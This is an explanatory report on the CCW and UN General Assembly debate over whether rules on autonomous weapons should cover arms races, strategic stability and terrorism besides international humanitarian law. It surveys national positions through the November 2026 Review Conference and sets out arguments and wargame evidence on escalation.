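# Should rules on autonomous weapons cover arms races, strategic stability and terrorism as well as humanitarian law?

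## What are governments disputing, and what have they agreed so far?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They have mostly asked whether armed forces can use them within international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, which chiefly protect civilians and limit suffering. Some governments also want rules on how the weapons could threaten security between states through arms races, faster escalation and spread to terrorist groups. Others prefer to limit the talks to IHL.

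Autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) and still undermine strategic stability. Suppose two rivals share a desert border, and one stations two thousand autonomous drones there, programmed to attack only the other's missile launchers and air-defense radars, all of them at least fifty kilometers from any village. The drones work as designed, military lawyers have found no fault with them, and every strike they made in a war could be lawful. The neighbor's generals are still alarmed, because the drones might destroy most of their launchers in the first half hour. They can buy their own drone fleet, or plan to fire their missiles at the first sign of trouble, before they lose them. Either response would make both countries less safe without breaking IHL.

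### Lawful attacks and stable rivalries

IHL puts three main demands on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. The rule of distinction allows them to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. Autonomy makes all three demands harder to meet, since the people responsible may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when.

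Humanitarian law's rules on attacks apply to both sides of a conflict, whoever started it. They don't limit how many lawful weapons a state may own or where it may station them in peacetime. The decision to go to war falls under a different body of law, the UN Charter.

Strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against each other, depends heavily on how many weapons a state has and where it puts them. In the desert case, the drones give the neighbor a reason to fire early in a crisis and a reason to arm long before one. A lawyer can judge the legality of each attack separately, but a general staff judges the whole opposing force and the worst it could do, so the drones can be destabilizing even if each attack is lawful. Conversely, a crude autonomous gun in a civil war might violate IHL every week without disturbing the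 balance between any two states.

### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and each state chooses which to join. The five protocols so far deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Autonomous weapons could become the subject of a sixth. The parties could also settle for something weaker, such as voluntary guidelines. Diplomats use "instrument" for any such agreement, whether or not it is legally binding.

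In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, recounts that the meetings began in 2014 and that a formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced them in 2017. Despite its name, the Group is made up of government delegations, and any party may send one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, campaign organizations and states outside the treaty can also attend and speak.

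The parties decide by consensus, so one determined objector can keep a sentence out of a report. An omission from a CCW text is therefore weak evidence of what most governments want. Russia, the United States, China, India and Pakistan did not block the sentences that do appear, so even a vague one carries some weight.

The convention does not confine the parties to IHL. Its 1980 preamble recalls the protection of civilians and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but it also expresses a wish to help end the arms race and build confidence among states. The preamble matters because the Group's mandates refer to the treaty's aims. In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", in a decision reproduced by the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025). Delegations can cite the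 preamble to support discussing arms races, or cite the protocols, which deal with harm to people, to oppose it.

### Security in the texts up to 2025

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven Guiding Principles, their first substantive agreement on the subject. Most of the principles concern IHL and human responsibility. Under the sixth, however, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, the risk that terrorist groups acquire the weapons, and the risk of proliferation, meaning the weapons' spread to further states or armed groups.

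That principle is the clearest CCW precedent for going beyond IHL, though a modest one. Under it, states "should" consider the risks, but they decide what to do about them. They have no duty under the principle to refuse a sale, report a theft or tell anyone the result of the assessment. The principle also covers only the danger of a weapon reaching people who should not have it. In the desert case, the army that bought the drones still has them, and no Guiding Principle deals with the fear they cause across the border.

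Governments went further in New York, where the UN General Assembly decides by majority and all 193 UN members have a vote. In Resolution 78/241, which Austria led in December 2023, the Assembly expressed concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on global security and on regional and international stability, including an emerging arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation, including to non-state actors. This list covers nearly the whole security agenda, but it appears in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons. In the operative part, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting report of July 2024, reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), summarises their submissions on definitions, concerns, possible benefits and next steps.

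A second Austrian-led resolution, 79/62 of December 2024, set up two days of informal consultations in New York, held in May 2025. They opened the discussion to states outside the CCW and included discussion of the Secretary-General's report, but produced no rules. Drafting stayed in Geneva, and the Dutch delegation explained it at the consultations. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, records that the Group had a three-year mandate for the first time and was to finish by the end of 2026, if possible a year sooner.

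In the third resolution of the series, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), numbered 80/57, the UN General Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, as well as IHL. Including the Charter is significant because it governs threats and the first use of force, which IHL does not.

All three resolutions had broad support. The UN General Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The vote on the 2025 resolution was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. Russia voted against all three, while the United States voted for the first two and against the third. The resolutions are not binding, and governments vote on each one as a whole, so the totals don't show how many would accept a binding rule on arms races.

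Meanwhile the Group in Geneva was working through a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), contains almost none of the security agenda. Its five parts cover a description of the weapons, general principles of IHL, prohibitions and limits on use, steps to take before deployment, and accountability. None of them mentions arms races, stability between states or terrorism, and even the 2019 wording on hacking and terrorist acquisition is missing.

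Under one paragraph, which touches on the spread of the weapons, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except for the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The restriction depends on whether a weapon can be used lawfully at all, not on who buys it, so a government could transfer a precise, lawful system to a reckless militia without violating this paragraph.

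Several of the limits on use might also help prevent escalation, although their drafters wrote them to protect civilians. Under these limits, states should restrict how long an operation lasts, the area it covers and how many engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time and cannot significantly change its mission without a human. A drone that stays inside its perimeter is less likely to start a fight by accident. But the two thousand drones in the desert could meet all these conditions and look just as threatening from across the border.

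### The elements text of September 2026

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. It contains the elements text, a set of possible rules for a future instrument. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

Paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes lethal autonomous weapon systems. Weapons and technical parts "operating together" count as such a system if the combination "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be "integrated" or "functionally integrated". Sari argues that the looser wording, together with the word "capable", could cover parts of a targeting network, such as a sensor that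 may or may not feed data to a weapon on a given day. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, the rules cover more, but it is also harder to say what counts as one weapon, and any future limit on numbers would depend on knowing that.

The chair put a further understanding on record just before adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Under this understanding, whether a system falls under the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Giving the system a class of targets and letting it choose which objects in that class to strike does not exclude it. The desert drones would therefore qualify.

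In den Bosch summarized the contents a week later for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties review the treaty about every five years. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists the description of the weapons, the application of IHL with its prohibitions and regulations, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and accountability. He mentions no element on arms races, strategic stability, proliferation or terrorism. This makes it very unlikely that the Group agreed on a separate set of security rules, since the chair would have had every reason to announce them. The 2019 safeguards may not be entirely absent, however, because a summary this general could leave out a phrase about theft or hacking among the risk measures.

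The evidence on transfer is more direct. On 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised draft without the former paragraph 34. Austria regretted the loss of a paragraph on "manufacturing and other issues", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session. This was probably the successor to the December paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Brazil and Belgium also regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the draft to cover the risks of transfer and of diversion, in which weapons reach people who were never meant to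 have them.

None of these delegations blocked the report. Austria later told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that fundamental changes had come from a few delegations at the last minute. This suggests that the paragraph was not restored during the final night. The chair's stated reason for removing it concerned the verb, so the removal does not establish that transfers fall outside the CCW's scope.

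Organizations that wanted strong rules had focused on keeping the draft's humanitarian core. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged the parties in August to preserve the draft as a baseline, beginning with paragraph 25. Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations and wanted to keep the paragraph on human control.

The text is also not legally binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, and France reminded delegates that the Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Group recommended only that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

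### The decision of November 2026

The decision about what came next lay with the 128 parties to the CCW, who met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The large majorities in New York did not bind them.

The talks finished in the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the parties had agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thoni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate". A mandate to negotiate would have implied that a treaty was the goal. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

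The Group will keep drafting rules until 2028, and the decision on whether they should be legally binding will not come before its recommendation, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (UNODA).

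The task Thoni announced, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems, is not restricted to IHL but does not mention security either. Thoni described the work more narrowly to AFP, saying the process should establish which weapons can be forbidden "according to international humanitarian law" and which can be regulated instead. That is one official's reading, but it matches the text the Group starts from, and a government that wants to add a paragraph on arms races or terrorists acquiring these weapons will need the consent of every other party.

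## Which governments want security risks covered, and which object?

Governments disagree about what the rules should cover and, separately, about how binding they should be. A binding treaty could deal only with protecting civilians, for example, while a voluntary code could cover arms races and terrorism. The ICRC wants binding rules, chiefly on humanitarian and ethical grounds. Russia opposes new restrictions, whatever they cover and whether or not they are binding.

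| Government or organization | Subject of the rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | IHL and security, with the work shared among several UN forums | Binding protocol |
| Palestine, Austria | Chiefly human control, with security as one reason for having rules | Binding treaty |
| ICRC | Chiefly humanitarian and ethical limits | Binding protocol |
| France, Germany | IHL and human control | Ready to negotiate, form still open |
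| United States, United Kingdom | IHL | Guidance on existing law rather than a treaty |
| India | IHL, with room for differing defense needs | No treaty for now |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | No new restrictions |
| China | A narrow ban on uncontrollable weapons | Open to a treaty when conditions are ripe |

Some states would mix the legal forms. Switzerland and Norway both want binding rules but would accept political commitments or guidelines alongside them.

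Headline counts of support usually measure how many governments want legally binding rules. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, gives the count midway through the November 2026 conference. That count doesn't show that all 98 governments want the treaty to deal with arms races.

### Pakistan's case

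The fullest argument for covering security is in Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), a working paper for the Group in Geneva. Pakistan argues that a government may start a war more readily if it can attack without losing soldiers. The weapons also make a pre-emptive strike more attractive, and the attacked state may retaliate, which could set off a cycle of reprisals. The paper also says that without restraints, governments will enter costly arms races, and that armed groups could obtain the weapons. Pakistan also warns of anonymous killings on foreign soil, after which the injured state might retaliate somewhere else.

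Pakistan argues that these dangers will weaken compliance with IHL, because states that face a technically superior enemy will look for unconventional ways to offset its advantage. If that is right, rules that ignore the military balance will also protect civilians less well. Pakistan's paper contains no cases or data to support any of these predictions.

India is the rival Pakistan has in mind. In 2021 Pakistan complained that advanced conventional weapons were eroding strategic stability in South Asia. In 2023 it told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that one state in the region was receiving advanced weapons despite its "destabilizing policies", and called for a regional balance of conventional forces. According to a press release from ISSI, an Islamabad think tank, a retired general who advises the managers of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal pointed to India's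 acquisition of Predator drones and of S-400 air-defense systems with built-in autonomy.

In a 2025 submission to the UN, Pakistan argued that AI-assisted surveillance could give a government false confidence that it could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. Autonomous conventional weapons could also leave leaders less time to contain a crisis between nuclear powers.

Pakistan's proposed rules do much less than its argument requires. They would ban weapons that decide on the use of force without human control, cannot tell civilians from combatants, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, and would have to operate within limits of time and space, stay away from civilians and allow a human to interrupt them. The paper has no rule on how many a state may own, where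 it may station them or whom it may sell them to. On arms races, Pakistan asks for restraint in military doctrine and confidence-building between states, but proposes no wording.

The ban could still help stability indirectly, because it would cover development and deployment as well as use. If switching on the two thousand drones on the desert border does not count as human control over the decision to use force, their owner could not have them, and the neighbor would have less to fear. But the owner could replace them with two thousand missiles under human control, which would alarm the neighbor's generals just as much.

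Pakistan is the most prominent advocate of security rules, but it now asks for less within the CCW than its reputation suggests. Its March 2023 paper called the security dimension essential to the Group's work. That October, Pakistan told the First Committee that the CCW talks centered on IHL and did not deal with effects on stability, and that other disarmament bodies should complement them. Its 2025 submission explicitly proposes that the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, take on the strategic risks while the CCW keeps the humanitarian, ethical and legal ones.

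### Security as a reason for a treaty

Most of Pakistan's apparent allies cite security as a reason for a treaty, but far fewer propose security rules to put in it. The State of Palestine (2023) listed security beside legal, ethical and humanitarian risks, then built its proposal on two bans, one on weapons that target people and one on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. Where it discusses security in detail, it means protection against hacking and outside interference. Its own experience gives it a more immediate concern than future arms races. The State of Palestine's *Working Paper* (2024) accuses governments of preferring to discuss theory instead of the use of AI and autonomous weapons against Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

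The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, told the Group in 2018 that autonomous weapons raise questions of international peace and security as well as ethical, legal and technical ones, and asked for a binding instrument. India belongs to the movement too, so the movement's joint statements don't reliably show what each member will accept in a negotiation. The African parties to the CCW have pressed mainly for negotiations to begin, and Algeria called for this on their behalf at the Group's last session in September 2026.

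Three regional declarations also call for a binding treaty. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué in February 2023 at a conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration that September and warned that armed groups could acquire them. West African states met in Freetown in April 2024 to discuss peace and security, so their communiqué is the closest of the three to Pakistan's concerns.

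Austria wants a CCW protocol and told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that the weapons' impact on peace and security made the protocol urgent. Its proposed rules, however, are based on human control. Stop Killer Robots (2023) grouped Austria's paper with those of Palestine and Pakistan because all three asked for new law against weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In a message to the New York consultations of May 2025, he called machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". In his 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, governments raised a wider range of humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and wanted a comprehensive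 response. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, counted submissions from 73 states and 33 civil society organizations.

The ICRC and the campaign groups focus more on humanitarian concerns than on security risks. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) mentions security among the concerns that new rules should address. But when the ICRC listed what remained to be done in September 2026, it named bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) urges governments to negotiate a treaty in a new forum, which would free the talks from the CCW's consensus rule. A new forum could adopt either narrow humanitarian rules or wider ones that also cover security risks.

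### The case for keeping to humanitarian law

The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted a revised joint paper in March 2023 (Moyes and Sohrabi, 2023, *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*). The group's draft articles set out prohibitions and other measures expressly "on the basis of international humanitarian law". Under these articles, states would not design autonomous weapons to attack civilians or spread terror among them, and would limit the weapons' targets, duration and area of operation where necessary to comply with the law.

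Supporters of this approach argue that IHL already binds every state in the talks and that much work remains to be done within it. In September 2026 the American delegation said that the Group still had to explain in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when states should review a system after modifying it. It suggested a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed, as a way to build confidence, that states voluntarily tell each other how they meet their IHL obligations. Such exchanges might reassure neighboring states a little, but they would cover legal compliance and not the size or purpose of a drone fleet.

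Even with discussion limited to IHL, the United States has not been easy to satisfy. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations found that too weak.

France, Germany and several other European states also base their position on IHL, but go further on rules. In 2022 they proposed a two-tier approach in which states would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons to ensure compliance with IHL. In September 2026 France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate. It wanted to fill gaps on legal reviews, testing, accountability and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

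India has other objections besides the breadth of the agenda. It told the preparatory committee that states face different security conditions and that rules should take everyone's concerns into account. It also warned against stigmatizing new technology, holding back legitimate research, and creating parallel sets of rules in other forums. It would rather have the Group continue deliberating and let states compare how they apply the agreed principles at home. Israel argues that autonomous weapons may serve humanitarian considerations as well as military necessity. A more precise weapon might spare civilians, and a broad ban would lose that benefit.

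"Security" has two meanings in this debate. Pakistan uses it for dangers that arise between states, such as arms races and first strikes. When India appeals to "security realities", it means a state's own need to defend itself, which is an argument for looser rules. Japan seems to use this second meaning too when it calls for balancing humanitarian and security considerations. But Pakistan also used the second meaning in 2023, when it praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate security interests.

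Russia holds that existing law, including IHL, fully covers weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing reason for preventive restrictions or bans. It would let each state decide how to exercise human control, and says the weapons have advantages under IHL. Limiting the agenda to IHL would not gain Russia's support for a treaty, because Russia rejects that narrower treaty too.

### China's narrow ban

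China fits neither camp. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and warned of miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability. Pakistan shares most of these concerns. Yet the ban China has proposed on autonomous weapons would barely affect the military balance.

In papers for the Group in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. In 2022 it called weapons with these features unacceptable, but it would allow highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off. A ban on the weapons China described would not cover the desert drones if their owner could recall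 them, however many there were. China could thus support a binding treaty that would do little to restrict its own forces, and still criticize its rivals for upsetting the strategic balance.

In September 2026 China told the preparatory committee only that it supported further rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept.

### Does the CCW's purpose exclude security?

The CCW's full name supports a humanitarian reading, since it refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or "have indiscriminate effects". The United Kingdom calls the CCW a key instrument of international humanitarian law. Brazil, which wants a binding protocol, describes it in nearly the same words.

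Pakistan answers by citing the CCW's preamble, which mentions general disarmament and ending the arms race. Its paraphrase is fair. In one sentence of the preamble, the parties wish to restrict the use of certain weapons and hope that success will help "the main talks on disarmament", which would aim to end the production, stockpiling and proliferation of those weapons. The drafters saw a connection between the CCW and arms control, but expected most arms control to happen elsewhere. Either side can therefore quote the sentence in support of its position, although a preamble only helps readers interpret a treaty and places no duties on the parties.

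The protocols are better evidence of what the CCW can do. Protocol I, on undetectable fragments, forbids only use, and Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, forbids only use and transfer, so Pakistan overstates them when it cites them as bans on production. The amended protocol on mines, however, forbids parties to transfer any mine to anyone except a state or an authorized state agency. CCW parties have therefore already adopted a binding rule against transferring a lawful weapon to armed groups.

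No protocol limits how many weapons a state may own, or restricts peacetime deployments to maintain a stable balance. The treaty's purpose allows for security rules, but its precedents support a rule on terrorists much better than a cap on rival states' drones.

### Would a wider agenda block consensus?

Each added subject gives 128 governments another reason to object. Limits on drone fleets would affect the war plans of the states that build them, and Singapore argues that a treaty without those states would hardly be effective. The Group also had only 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, which the United States said was not enough to settle several questions about international humanitarian law.

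Procedure is also a barrier to covering security risks. In September 2026 Russia said that the Review Conference's committee on new weapons should take up a new topic only if a state had formally proposed it and it already had consensus. Russia was resisting discussion of gender and of explosive weapons in towns, but the same test would exclude arms races.

But the narrow agenda has not produced easy agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down November deal to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, who were resisting commitments in a text that already left out nearly all the security risks. By contrast, no party blocked the 2019 Guiding Principle on hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation. A sentence about terrorists is fairly easy to accept because it doesn't restrict any government's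 arsenal. The consensus objection is much stronger against limits on the numbers or deployment of weapons.

In March 2026, some delegations rejected language on human control because existing IHL does not contain it. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether the words have appeared in IHL before. Pakistan was defending human control, but its reasoning would apply equally to a rule on stability.

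The supporters of wider rules have not made security a condition for starting negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, which was almost entirely about international humanitarian law. Pakistan and Palestine endorsed the statement as a working paper, according to Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. They may have hoped to add security rules later, since a basis for negotiation is not a final treaty. By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported negotiations on the rolling text.

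The complaints after the Group finished its work suggest similar priorities. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the preparatory committee, which is not an official record, Brazil, Ireland, Norway, Mexico and Cuba regretted the loss of language on predictability or traceability. Ireland, Cuba and Panama also regretted the loss of references to ethics, and Ireland and Norway wanted stronger checks on systems that are modified or whose mission changes. These delegations did not list arms races among the losses. The earlier drafts had barely mentioned arms races, but the delegations could still have named the subject as a gap and chose to name others.

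### Do the positions follow military interests?

Governments' positions largely follow their security interests. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces than India and would gain from a balance that held India back. India has a disputed border with China, so it has reason to resist limits that suit Pakistan. The United States, Russia and Israel develop advanced weapons and would give up more than most states under strict rules. The ban China supports would leave its large drone industry almost untouched. Costa Rica, which hosted the Belén conference, has no army, so it would give up little under strict rules.

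ISSRA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, from a research institute at Pakistan's National Defence University, suggests that Pakistan's strong stance may have been premature because India will inevitably develop these weapons. It still favors continuing to work for a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly, where the roughly thirty states it counts as developing such weapons would have less power to block one. Pakistan's 2023 proposal similarly warns that if the talks fail, states will have to defend themselves with whatever capabilities they have.

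Governments' interests don't fully explain their positions. France and Germany have large arms industries but still joined the call for negotiations, and Pakistan's proposed bans would bind its own forces as well as India's. A self-interested argument can also be correct. Pakistan would benefit from limits on Indian drones whether or not they make war more likely, so its motives aren't evidence about that risk.

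## Do autonomous weapons make arms races and escalation more likely?

Autonomous weapons probably make arms races and escalation more likely, but the case rests more on reasoning than on observed events. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them. He writes mainly about AI in nuclear forces, but there is also little evidence about conventional autonomous weapons, because they are so new.

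The main arguments date from the 2010s. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, predicted that the weapons would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises harder to control. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and recommended a ban. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines what happens when weapons act faster and people control them less. In a talk of the same name, outlined on GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he used examples from military history to examine arms races, crises and escalation in wartime.

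### Pressure to delegate

A remotely piloted drone's signals can take up to a few seconds to travel, its operator needs time to think, and an enemy can jam the link. A drone that chooses its own targets avoids all three problems, so it can fire first in a close fight. Once one side has such drones, the other side's generals have a reason to stop requiring human approval, even if they think the requirement is wise.

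Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would let machines decide to kill only where events moved faster than human reactions. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

A technological lead may not last long either. Autonomy is largely software, which others can copy or steal, and many of the sensors come from civilian industry. By the time Altmann and Sauer wrote, the price of laser sensors for self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They argued that any country developing armed drones could add some autonomy, and counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001.

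A rival may also respond to autonomous weapons with other kinds of weapons. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird of the American research institute RAND expected Russia to respond to American autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, because it lacked the money to match them. Counting only autonomous weapons would miss this kind of arms race.

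### Two rivals: an illustration

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two rival countries each choose whether to keep requiring human approval for attacks or let their weapons attack without it. Higher numbers mean a better outcome, and the first number in each cell is country A's.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

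If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 for keeping it too and 4 for delegating, because its drones would win a sudden fight. If B delegates, A gets 1 for keeping human approval and 2 for delegating. A therefore delegates whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3, even if neither government is aggressive.

Now suppose that delegating alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the drones sometimes shoot down their owner's aircraft, or because the rival has hidden its launchers well. A country that expects its rival to keep human approval now does better to keep it too (3 rather than 2.5), so mutual restraint becomes stable once each trusts the other. But a country that expects its rival to delegate will still delegate (2 rather than 1). With these numbers, keeping human approval is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is keeping it exceeds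 two in three.

Enemies would find it hard to trust each other that much, and inspectors would struggle to reassure them. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy could be little more than a checkbox on a control screen. An autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one may look identical, and the owner could restore the autonomous software within minutes of an inspection.

Real governments choose more than once, which can encourage restraint. If the rival in the first set of numbers needs a year to catch up, the country that delegates gets 4 in the first year and 2 in each later year. After two years its total is 6, the same as under mutual restraint, and from the third year it falls behind. A patient government might therefore hold back, but only if it expects its rival to notice cheating and respond.

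Perfect compliance with IHL would not change any of these numbers. In the desert case, delegating is advantageous because the drones reach the launchers sooner, and launchers are lawful targets.

### Escalation at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a severe crisis, where each side's software has a fraction of a second to evade an attack or shoot back. One swarm misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires, and the other detects the attack and returns fire. Before an officer can understand what is on the screen, the two countries are in a battle that neither government ordered. Their armies could not have tested how the swarms would interact, because neither had the other's software.

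Similar interactions between computer programs have caused extreme price swings in commerce. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon was priced at $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices plunging, until automatic circuit breakers suspended the trading. No authority can impose such a pause on two armies, as a stock exchange can on its traders.

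The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that autonomous weapons could be destabilizing even if they worked properly, because combat could become too fast for people to control. Some American writers call this "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity".

Fear of how fast these weapons act can also give leaders the same reason to strike first as the generals in the desert case. Laird argues that once fighting starts, leaders may have no time to exchange messages or consider a way out. He also worries that if one side eases its attacks to signal that it is open to talks, the other side's weapons, programmed to exploit every opening, might attack harder.

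His most specific scenario is set around 2030 in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defenses and command posts there to help expel an invasion force. NATO's commanders consider this an ordinary conventional campaign, but Russia's leaders see an attack on networks that also protect their nuclear forces, and may escalate while they still can. The same strikes by crewed aircraft would create much of this danger, so autonomy adds to it mainly by making the attack faster and more effective.

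Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt the gloomier predictions. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. Tired or angry people make mistakes too. Software that detects an attack sooner could give a leader more time to think. Speed can also help the side that has it, though Horowitz notes in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed could bring defeat sooner as well as victory.

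These objections are strongest for weapons whose failure would be a disaster for their owner. An army will probably test a nuclear warning system more thoroughly than a cheap border drone, even though the drone could also start a fight. Horowitz also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little, so the early years of deployment could be the most dangerous.

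### Wargames with autonomous weapons

RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players managed a crisis in which the opposing forces had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, so a government might choose a riskier setting because it looks risky to the enemy.

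RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how often it would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated with ordinary weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The researchers varied how accurate a new AI-enabled weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second round, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but teams chose differently when China sought to escalate than when it wanted to keep the status quo.

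This suggests that after an accident, leaders may pay more attention to the rival's intentions than to the technical details. But every team had the AI weapon and saw it misfire, so the experiment can't show whether a crewed weapon would have caused less trouble. The players were also on the side that fired, and the side that suffered the casualties might have reacted more strongly.

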